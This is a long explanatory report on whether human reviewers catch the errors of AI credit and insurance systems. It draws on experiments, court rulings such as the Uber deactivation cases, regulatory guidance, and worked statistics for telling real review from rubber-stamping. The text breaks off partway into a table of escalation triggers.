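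If Dana's father lived in Germany, his best protection against a refusal by software alone would be the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions that use health data. The insurer could avoid those restrictions by having an employee genuinely assess the claim, and the GDPR does not require that employee to have any medical knowledge of hips.

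## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Lawmakers who require human review expect the reviewer to notice when the AI is wrong. Experiments and lenders' records suggest that reviewers sometimes do, mostly when they have relevant information that the model lacks. They are less reliable at correcting a model's bias, because they have biases of their own and can also pick up the model's.

Wrongful refusals are the hardest mistakes to study. A bank's records show whether approved borrowers defaulted, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. Many field studies therefore measure defaults or profits on approved loans, although a right to human review mainly helps applicants who were refused.

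### A discriminatory model and 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Its researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). A conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the set-up in more detail.

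The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to show how well they worked. To measure how reliably they repaid, the researchers lent each of them 100 experimental units (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and let them choose how much to give back.

The team used these results to train a "generic" and a "fair" model for each task. All the models used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

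Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. As a small incentive to choose well, the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

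The professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With a generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They had read a warning about the model's bias and could see it on the screen, but their choices still shifted towards that bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

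The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They followed it so rarely that they earned no more than the people without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. This aversion can coexist with the model's influence on gender bias, because a reviewer may reject much of the model's advice and still end up closer to its biases. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching mistakes.

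The team also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The experiment is a good test of whether reviewers counteract bias, but it reveals little about whether they would find Dana's missing salary. The professionals could not open a bank statement or phone an applicant. The researchers had deliberately restricted the models to information the professionals would also see, so the professionals had no extra facts. Returning part of a €4 stake also differs from repaying a four-year loan. The researchers did not test the models on separate applicants, so the advice may have been better in the experiment than it would be for new people.

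### An earlier test with lay people

Ben Green and Yiling Chen had found similar weaknesses in 2019. They recruited people online to make predictions about borrowers and about criminal defendants awaiting trial, with a risk model to help them. The researchers proposed three standards for this kind of work, which the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) sets out:

- People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it.
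- They should judge their own and the algorithm's performance correctly, and rely on the algorithm accordingly.
- They should use the algorithm without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

Participants in Green and Chen's study consistently met only the accuracy standard. They could not tell how good their own predictions or the model's were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They also showed bias in how they used it.

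Bank credit officers may have more training than people recruited online, but the Joint Research Centre found similar problems among participants with relevant experience. They worked in banking and human resources, and over half of them often used decision-support systems in their jobs.

### Loan evaluators who saw the model's reasons

In a more recent experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators received about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone.

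In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which the evaluators corrected a real error. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right. Showing the evaluators its rationale did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it helped them disagree when it was wrong.

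Contradictions in the algorithm's reasoning were particularly useful for catching mistakes. Dana's officer, for instance, might see six years with the same employer listed as a strength and a sudden drop in salary listed as a weakness. People sometimes take a pay cut without changing jobs, but it is unusual enough that the officer might open the statements and find the parental leave.

Lu also said the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is the most encouraging result for someone in Dana's position, since few studies measure wrongful rejections. However, evaluators who disagreed too much made the decisions worse.

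In a related field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators decided best when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. That combination also reduced gender bias. Because two researchers worked on both papers, the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

The Joint Research Centre also showed its professionals explanations, but this did not improve their performance. One plausible reason is that an explanation helps mainly when the reviewer can compare it with something else. For example, an officer who sees the explanation "low income" can spot a mistake if there is a payslip next to it, but otherwise has no way to check.

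These studies concern systems that score or rank people. Checking a language model's summary of a medical file is a different task for a claims handler. The summary may read well but omit a crucial sentence, and she would need to read the file to notice. The lending results therefore offer little reassurance about that kind of review.

### Suppliers who could adjust the score

Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay later for goods. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company whose AI model scores these customers and recommends how much credit to give them. Their experiment covered 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers.

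The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the recommendation. After the slider appeared, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more among suppliers who had it than among the others. Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

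Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in the slider group. A "default" meant that a customer who had been paying on time fell up to 30 days behind, which is much milder than failing to repay a bank loan. Customers' average credit score, weighted by the credit they received, also improved two to three points more on a scale from 0 to 100.

Almost all of this benefit came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media, apparently because the model already had enough information about them. Suppliers had information about the more obscure customers that the model lacked, such as a promise to pay from a buyer whose finances looked weak.

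The slider group did worse on late payments among customers that several suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have accepted more risk to win business, since their orders rose 68% more than those of the other group. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the effects as stronger in competitive markets but doesn't mention the worse payment record. The result for these customers needs more caution than the overall finding.

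The experiment tested the effect of giving people more discretion, not the effect of having human review at all, because suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too. Across the whole sample, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The experiment was short, and the researchers did not register their plan in advance, which matters most for the comparisons between types of customer. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of lenders who trust their staff with lenders who don't.

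### Human underwriters against automatic ones

Human review could also fail because people are worse at the task than the machine they check. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that introduced automatic underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the machine or human underwriters, and roughly 140,000 became loans.

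The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more. A borrower whom both the machine and the human would have approved might well have preferred the human's loan.

The underwriters did especially badly where they had a reason to be lenient. The lender restricted high-risk loans above 125% of the car's value, and underwriters who wanted to win a deal could offer a risky borrower a good rate just below that limit. Three years later, the default rate in this range was eight percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

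The abstract of the published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that automated and human underwriting performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that the human underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is evidence against the common view that people should handle the difficult cases. HIIG, a German research institute, for example, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

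The underwriters decided without the machine's advice, so the experiment did not test human review of AI. An underwriter who performs worse than the machine overall could still correct some of its errors. The researchers could only follow loans that the lender made, so they could not tell whether the underwriters or the machine wrongly refused more people.

The machine's advantage may also depend on normal conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automatic and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automated more decisions above certain credit scores, so she compared similar borrowers just above and below those scores. She found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic, but after it began, automatically underwritten loans defaulted more often than those underwritten by people.

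Human underwriters responded to the crisis by lending smaller amounts for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated, while the models still relied on data from before the pandemic. The higher interest rates on automatic loans may explain part of the gap. Her main comparison covers people with fairly good credit scores, but she found a similar pattern among riskier borrowers when she compared fully automated lenders with those that also used people.

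The two studies are consistent if "unusual" and "complex" mean different things. A borrower with seven debts and an irregular payment history is complex, but the model was probably trained on thousands of similar cases and can weigh the details better than a person. An unusual borrower, such as one whose employer closed yesterday, may have a very simple file that no longer describes her situation. A human reviewer who knows about the closure has an advantage in the second case.

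### Automation and racial disparities in pandemic loans

Human involvement can also introduce bias that an automated process would have avoided. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, a 2024 paper by Sabrina Howell and co-authors, examined the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made government-backed loans to American small businesses during the pandemic. It found that Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses.

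Khoei cites the paper as evidence that automation reduces discriminatory practices in lending. The paper does suggest that a human step can disadvantage applicants, but Howell and her co-authors identified other causes besides bias. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks serve businesses farther away.

The lenders in this programme bore no credit risk, so the automated systems did not need to predict who would default. Software for processing these applications need not reproduce old discrimination the way a credit model that learns from past lending can. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a bank's credit officers are fairer than its scoring model. It also compares different lenders and periods without randomly assigning applications to people or machines.

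### What officers add and what they take away

The most detailed evidence on actual human review comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the loans it approved in 2024. An AI model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then met the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision.

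The company had used AI to make all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought officers back. One reason was a new cap on interest rates, which limited how much more the company could charge for loans the model rated as risky. The company also wanted to reach small businesses for which the standard data was less informative.

For each loan, the researchers compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. On average, the officers improved on the recommendation, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. The researchers express each factor's influence as a share of that standard deviation, which converts roughly as follows.

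| What the researchers looked at | Examples | Associated change in profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is hard to put into data | Family support, business prospects, the story behind a lawsuit | 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher |
| Conflicts of interest and weak supervision | Officer and borrower from the same home town; an officer behind colleagues on approvals | 0.6 to 1.0 points lower |
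| Distrust of the AI, and mental fatigue | Asking again for data the AI had already processed; busy hours; days around holidays | 0.2 to 1.4 points lower |

On a loan of 300,000 yuan, the largest harmful effect would cost the company about 4,300 yuan, while the most useful kind of extra information would earn it about 1,350. A tired or conflicted officer could therefore easily cancel out what a well-informed one adds. The average effect was still positive, because most decisions did not involve the worst conditions.

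Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model on an earlier group of more than 30,000 Chinese small-business loans. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the model did better because the officers used fewer pieces of hard data and gave more weight to whatever stood out. This supports having officers gather facts that the model lacks and leaving the model to combine the numbers. Dana's case fits this arrangement well, because her officer would only need to correct the salary, not predict defaults better than the model.

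Chen and colleagues' results are correlations from one company, and they cover only approved loans. The officers in the study also met every applicant, which gave them a much better chance to learn something new than an officer who has to confirm eighty refusals in a day.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green later used the experimental evidence to criticize the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that these policies can cause harm as well as fail.

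He argues that policymakers assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. As a result, he says, officials will approve flawed or controversial algorithms that they should have rejected, because they think a person will catch the errors. When someone is harmed, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to be in charge.

By this argument, the managers at Dana's bank would buy the income software, knowing that it makes mistakes, because an officer will check every refusal. The officer would confirm nearly all of them. When Dana complained, the managers would blame the officer for not opening the statements, although they had given the officer no time to do so.

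Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It would then need public, democratic approval before adopting the system. A public vote on each credit model would make little sense for private banks, but supervisors could still demand evidence that human review works before they count it as a safeguard.

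The first step of Green's argument is well supported where reviewers face bias or have no extra information, but it is too sweeping for cases like the microloan and trade credit experiments, in which people improved the results. The second step is harder to test. None of the studies here measures whether managers accept worse models because a person will review the output, though some regulators create an incentive to do so by letting firms count human involvement as a reason for lighter controls.

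There is some evidence that a human presence makes customers more trusting. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a human banker. Giving the banker the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, particularly on riskier decisions, according to the paper's abstract.

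The extra trust left customers better off in that experiment because the advice was good. The same trust could hurt them if the advice were bad and the banker had only signed it. Green's concern about legitimacy therefore seems reasonable, even though human involvement helped in this experiment.

His criticism applies less to review that a customer requests. Dana gives the reviewer a payslip and a specific complaint, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked. The high reversal rate in the American nursing-facility appeals also suggests that a second review can change many decisions. But such a review helps only people who ask for it, and most of those patients did not.

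### Can training, interfaces and incentives repair review?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers would catch more mistakes if firms trained them better, showed them more useful screens and rewarded careful work. The studies support some of these remedies more than others.

The evidence that warning reviewers helps is weak. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Longer training might work better, especially if reviewers learned how their past decisions turned out, which these participants never did. The idea is sensible but has little evidence behind it, because these studies didn't test that kind of training.

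The evidence for better interfaces is stronger. Wang and colleagues found that showing people the algorithm's rationale made their corrections more effective, and Lu and Zhang found that explanations worked best alongside plenty of information. For Dana's bank, that means showing the officer the recorded salary, the payments behind it and any obvious contradiction. A more elaborate explanation of the 12% would be less useful, because the model calculated it correctly from the wrong income.

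Incentives can improve or worsen reviewers' decisions. The car lender's underwriters had an incentive to win deals, and their worst loans were concentrated where that incentive was strongest. On 1 July 2024, the Chinese lender changed its officers' incentives to explicitly count the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that after the change, officers' extra information became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

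Rewarding officers for loan quality also ignores the applicants they refuse. If an officer's bonus falls when a borrower defaults but not when the bank turns away someone who would have repaid, the officer has good reason to leave Dana's refusal in place. A bank could correct this by having a colleague re-examine a sample of refusals and counting the errors against the officer as well.

Even when reviewers work under good conditions, the model still needs fixing. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender from the model eliminated the gender bias in the final choices, which the warning had failed to do. The nationality bias remained because it came from the professionals themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the joint decisions of people and AI, since a bank that tested only its model would have missed the bias of its staff.

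## How can a firm or supervisor tell real review from a rubber stamp?

Researchers can count a reviewer's mistakes when they set the task and know the right answers. A bank usually has only a log of what its officers did. The log may look the same whether an officer studied eighty refusals or clicked through them, and no single figure from it can show which happened. The most direct test is to put files with known errors into the officer's queue, though a precise result requires hundreds of such files.

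### What the legal texts ask of a reviewer

Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, merely approving the machine's output does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the firm assesses its system's privacy risks, it should also record how far people take part in decisions and at what stage.

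In July 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published questions that firms can ask about their people, technology, design, process and governance. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists credit applications among the decisions covered. In an earlier draft, the authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. An officer who has that power but never overrules a wrong decision would not meet this standard.

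The UK's ICO is stricter about timing in its draft guidance of March 2026. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB from a company that assesses AI systems, reports that the draft requires a person to review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, so the committee that chose the 8% cut-off at Dana's bank would not count as involved in her refusal. A bank that relies on spot checks would therefore have to give customers the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

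| | European guidelines, 2018 | ICO draft, March 2026 | Colorado statute, from 2027 | FSB draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Draft guidance | Binding | Voluntary practices |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can change the outcome, with discretion | Can approve, modify or override | Can intervene |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained in the system's logic and limits | Trained | Understands what the system can and cannot do |
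| Information | Considers all relevant data | Has what she needs to change the outcome | Considers the available primary evidence | Can assess the outputs |
| Independence from the machine | Has actual influence on the result | Does more than endorse the output | Must not default to the output | Has an incentive to review thoroughly |

California's definition of human involvement also combines authority, competence and information. Time is rarely a separate condition, but a reviewer needs it to consider all the relevant data.

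Independence is the hardest condition to check because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. To make it more likely, EthicAI suggests that reviewers in critical cases form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. It also suggests that reviewers work apart from teams with commercial targets and face no penalty for disagreeing with the system.

### What Uber could not show

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only raised the alarm and two members of its risk team made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's internal protocols told them to examine other facts as well. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the two employees had to agree, and that the lower court had accepted their decision as human intervention in the first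 trial.

The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or numbers of drivers the team had spoken to before permanently closing an account. But Uber had interviewed the fourth driver first, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened in his case.

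A bank in the same position would need more than a written procedure and two signatures. If an investigator had phoned Dana about the fraud alert and noted her answers, the bank could show what the investigator added. The court did not make an interview compulsory, so a record of which statements an officer opened and what the officer concluded from them might also be enough. The ruling comes from one country's appeal court and concerns accusations of fraud, where hearing the person's side matters more than in a routine loan refusal. Courts elsewhere may require less of a lender.

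The court also decided a second Uber case and one against Ola, another ride company, that day. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court treated several processes as automated decisions across the three rulings, including the calculation of fraud probability scores. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in *SCHUFA* eight months later.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the right to an explanation can also depend on whether the review was real. In the Ola ruling, the court required information complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get the information either. Metikoš objects that an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers the wider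 reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. The narrow reading also creates a practical problem, because a customer may need the explanation to show that the review was a sham. The Amsterdam court eased this problem by expecting Uber to explain what its employees had done.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, so the fine doesn't settle how much a human reviewer must do. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. None of these decisions concerned a bank or an insurer. In insurance, the patients' case against Cigna over bulk denials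 could produce a ruling on nominal review.

### The override rate

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate, but a low rate can mean either a good model or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two banks' models each refuse 1,000 people, and neither bank's reviewers overturn a correct refusal.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the model | 10 | 90 |
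| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 1 | 81 |

A high override rate can also mislead. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice and still absorbed its gender bias. Setting a target makes the rate worthless, because an officer who must override 5% of her eighty refusals can meet the target by reversing any four.

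The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests that firms track overrides and analyse the patterns in them. For AI agents, it suggests investigating people who consistently approve recommendations unchanged, as well as cases where people override an agent so often, or in such a way, that the agent itself seems faulty.

EthicAI objects that the FSB describes meaningful oversight without giving firms a test for it. The company has a commercial interest in such tests, but the objection is fair. A fixed minimum override rate would not be an adequate test, because Bank A and Bank B would either both pass or both fail.

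An investigation can separate the two explanations. Suppose Dana's officer confirmed all 1,600 refusals she saw last month. A colleague re-examines a random 200 of them without seeing the officer's decisions or the model's score, and finds that 6 were wrong. That 3% error rate suggests about 48 wrong refusals in the whole month. Allowing for chance, the number probably lies between 22 and 102, and the officer caught none of them. If the colleague had found no errors, the officer's confirmations might have been justified, although up to nearly 2% of the refusals could still have been wrong.

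### Time, agreement and appeals

Very short review times are strong evidence of a rubber stamp. ProPublica reported that reviews at Cigna took 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too little time for anyone to read a medical file. Cigna disputes the account. A supervisor can often find the problem from the staff rota alone. An officer assigned 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If the officer needs fifteen minutes to check a set of bank statements, they can properly review only 32 files.

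A long review time proves much less than a short one, because an officer may open a file and then do something else. A log of which documents she opened is more useful, though she can learn to open them without reading. Average times also hide differences between files. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of seventy easy files and half an hour on each of ten difficult ones may be doing her job well.

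Firms can also give the same files to two reviewers and compare their answers. The raw agreement rate is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If two officers each confirm 95% of refusals at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of files by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two officers who each confirm 95% of refusals and agree on 91% of files have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

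Even a high kappa doesn't show that the officers are right. If both see the model's score first, they may agree because both follow it. Uber required its two employees to agree, but that did not persuade the appeal court that their review was real. Low agreement may only mean that the files are difficult or the bank's lending policy is vague.

Customer appeals can reveal faults that no internal check would find, but a low number may only mean that customers don't know they can appeal. A high reversal rate may reflect new documents rather than careless review, and a firm can lower the rate by rejecting good appeals. EthicAI recommends logging appeals and looking for patterns, which might have shown Dana's bank that several complaints came from people returning from parental leave.

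EthicAI also recommends that firms judge oversight by what happens to customers as well as by how staff carry it out. When a bank refuses a loan, it has no repayments to observe, so the closest substitute is to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those of people who never complained.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

A bank can test a reviewer directly by copying old files, changing one fact in each, and mixing the copies into her normal work. One file might contain a salary that the software has misread, with the correct payslip attached. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests but not which files are fake, and the bank must remove the fakes before they affect its records or a real customer.

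Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 inserted errors. Her detection rate is 60%, but another 50 files might have given a different result. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain her true rate.

A supervisor could use this result to reject a bank's claim that the reviewer catches 80% of errors like these, but could not conclude that she catches more than half, because 50% lies inside the interval. The bank also could not say that a colleague who caught 34 of 50 was better, since a difference of four files could easily be due to chance.

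The uncertainty matters to customers. If the model wrongly refuses 300 people a month and real errors are as easy to spot as the inserted ones, a 60% detection rate would leave 120 of them refused. At the ends of the interval, the number would be 84 or 162.

For a tighter estimate, the approximate number of test cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected detection rate and d is the margin of error on either side. With p at 0.6, a margin of ten percentage points needs about 92 cases and a margin of five points about 369. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. At one test file per working day, a single reviewer would need about a year and a half to reach 369.

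A bank could collect enough test results faster by pooling several reviewers, but the average could hide the difference between one who catches nearly every error and one who catches almost none. Repeating the same kind of error is also a problem, because testing a reviewer on fifty misread salaries gives little evidence of whether they would notice a forged document or another person's debt on the file.

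The bank must also include correct refusals in the test and count how many the reviewer flags, because a reviewer who overrides every refusal would catch all 50 errors. A reviewer who flags 60% of the wrong files and 5% of the correct ones can tell them apart to some extent, but one who flags 60% of both does no better than chance.

Inserted errors can make a reviewer look better than she is if they are too obvious or too frequent. A change from €3,000 to €300 is easier to spot than three months of plausible but reduced pay. Someone who finds an error in every fifth file will probably stay more alert than someone who finds one a week. Using past mistakes that customers uncovered, at roughly the rate they really occur, makes the test more realistic but slower.

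A small lender can find a serious problem without hundreds of test files. If an officer catches only 4 of 20 inserted errors, the confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 8% to 42%. That range is wide, but it is good evidence that she misses more than half of errors like these.

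## Should people review every AI decision or only the critical ones?

For most loans and insurance policies, reviewing selected decisions should do more good than reviewing all of them, but only if the firm selects well and also checks some decisions it did not select. The case for having a person review every refusal is much stronger when a mistake can do grave harm before anyone corrects it, as when a health insurer refuses hospital care.

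### The case for reviewing everything

A bank that reviews only some decisions has to guess where its model will go wrong. Dana's bank would not have selected parental leave cases for review, because nobody there knew that the software misread them. An officer who opened every file would at least have seen Dana's statements.

Reviewing every decision also treats customers alike. If a bank has people check large loans and leaves small ones to software, someone who needs €2,000 to repair the car she drives to work gets less care than someone who wants €40,000 for a new kitchen, even though a refusal may well hurt her more.

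Reviewing every decision also makes responsibility clearer, because a named officer decides each case and nobody has to argue about whether the file should have gone to a person. That clarity is worth less if the officer has six minutes per file, since she may be blamed for a model output she had little time to check.

### A human decision as a matter of respect

Some people would want a person to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes. They think a refusal that changes an applicant's life should come from someone who can understand what it means to the applicant and has to answer for it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, mainly about criminal trials. They argue that those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A scoring model doesn't meet this condition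 because, unlike a credit officer, it will never need a mortgage.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be a better goal than a right to a human one.

The argument from respect does not require a person to review every decision. An officer who confirms Dana's refusal in ten seconds shows her no more respect than leaving the decision to the software would. Reviewing fewer applications carefully, or providing a human reviewer to anyone who wants one, would be more respectful. The argument also has little force for approvals, since few people feel slighted when software approves their loan immediately.

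### The case for choosing

If a model is right 97 times in 100, an officer who reviews every decision spends nearly all day on routine files that contain no errors. The experiments on human reviewers give little reason to expect that she will still be alert when an error comes up.

Human review can also cost more than the AI itself. Wei You Pan of MongoDB, writing in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while AI processing made up 20% to 25%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Pan's company sells software to firms that build such systems and a credit model has different costs from a customer-service agent. Pan accepts that a firm may need to keep some checks for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

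### When a review is worth its cost

A simple formula shows when review does more good than harm. Review a decision if

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × K

The left side is the average benefit, which is the chance that the AI is wrong (p) times the chance that the reviewer corrects it (d) times the harm that the correction avoids (H). The right side is the cost of the review (c) plus the harm that the reviewer may do when the AI was right, which is the chance that she overturns a correct decision (f) times the harm that follows (K).

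Suppose a bank is deciding which refusals to review. Its reviewers correct 60% of wrongful refusals and overturn 2% of correct ones. A wrongful refusal denies the applicant a useful loan, and a wrongful approval leaves her with debts she can't repay. Either mistake does $2,000 of harm. Each review costs $10. All the figures are invented.

| Per refusal reviewed | Average refusal, p = 3% | Flagged refusal, p = 15% |
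|---|---|---|
| Benefit from corrected mistakes | $36.00 | $180.00 |
| Cost of the review | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Harm from overturning correct refusals | $38.80 | $34.00 |
| Result | Loss of $12.80 | Gain of $136.00 |

Review breaks even at an error rate of p = (c + f × K) ÷ (d × H + f × K), which here is 50 ÷ 1,240, or about 4%. Below that rate, review does more harm than good.

A bank that reviews only flagged refusals can miss mistakes. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 30 of them. If the bank's triggers flag 100 of the refusals, including 15 of the mistakes, the other 15 mistakes go unreviewed.

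| | No review | Review all 1,000 | Review the 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 0 | About 19 | About 2 |
| All wrong decisions | 30 | About 31 | About 23 |
| Net result | $0 | Loss of $12,800 | Gain of $13,600 |

Reviewing everything leaves slightly more wrong decisions than reviewing nothing, but it corrects 18 wrongful refusals, while targeted review corrects only nine. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval would set H at $4,000. The break-even point would then fall to about 2%, and reviewing every refusal would be worthwhile.

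The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. In the first example, their own mistakes cost nearly four times as much as the $10 review itself. If they overturned only 0.5% of correct refusals, the break-even point would fall to about 1.7%, again low enough to justify reviewing everything. If they were so tired that they corrected only 10% of mistakes, the break-even point would rise to about 21%, and even the flagged cases would not be worth reviewing. A heavy workload can cause such tiredness, so a bank can't assume that its reviewers will perform as well on 1,000 files as on 100.

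The amount of harm matters as much. If a wrongful refusal did $20,000 of harm, as it might when a patient needs hospital care, and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even point would be about 0.4%. That supports the American state laws that require a clinician to review every medical denial.

A bank can estimate the error rates by re-examining past decisions and testing reviewers on decisions it knows are wrong. It can't measure H and K this way, because they depend partly on how much weight the bank gives to a customer's loss.

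### Whose losses count

A bank that counts only its own losses will review too little. Refusing Dana might cost it $200 in lost profit, while lending to someone who defaults could cost it $2,000. With H at $200 and the other figures unchanged, review is worthwhile for the bank only if the chance of a mistake is above about 31%. The bank would then leave even the flagged refusals unreviewed, although reviewing them does a lot of good overall.

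Better Markets, an American public-interest group, argued in its reply to the FSB's consultation on AI that firms may have little incentive to manage risks such as discrimination when the harm falls largely on others. It also worried that firms would use "proportionality" as an excuse to do less. It wants the minimum level of oversight to depend on how risky and important each use of AI is, not on the firm's size or how much control the firm wants to apply.

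Two banks with the same model and equally good reviewers could reach opposite conclusions just because one bank left the customer out of H, so supervisors have good reason to ask how a bank arrived at its figures.

### How a firm chooses its triggers

A useful escalation trigger picks out cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong, where a mistake would do more harm, or where a reviewer has a better chance of correcting it. Pan suggests looking at the impact on the customer, the value at risk, whether the firm can reverse the decision, and how uncertain the decision is. China's internet lending rules require banks to set triggers but let them choose which ones to use.

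| Trigger | Why a person should look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
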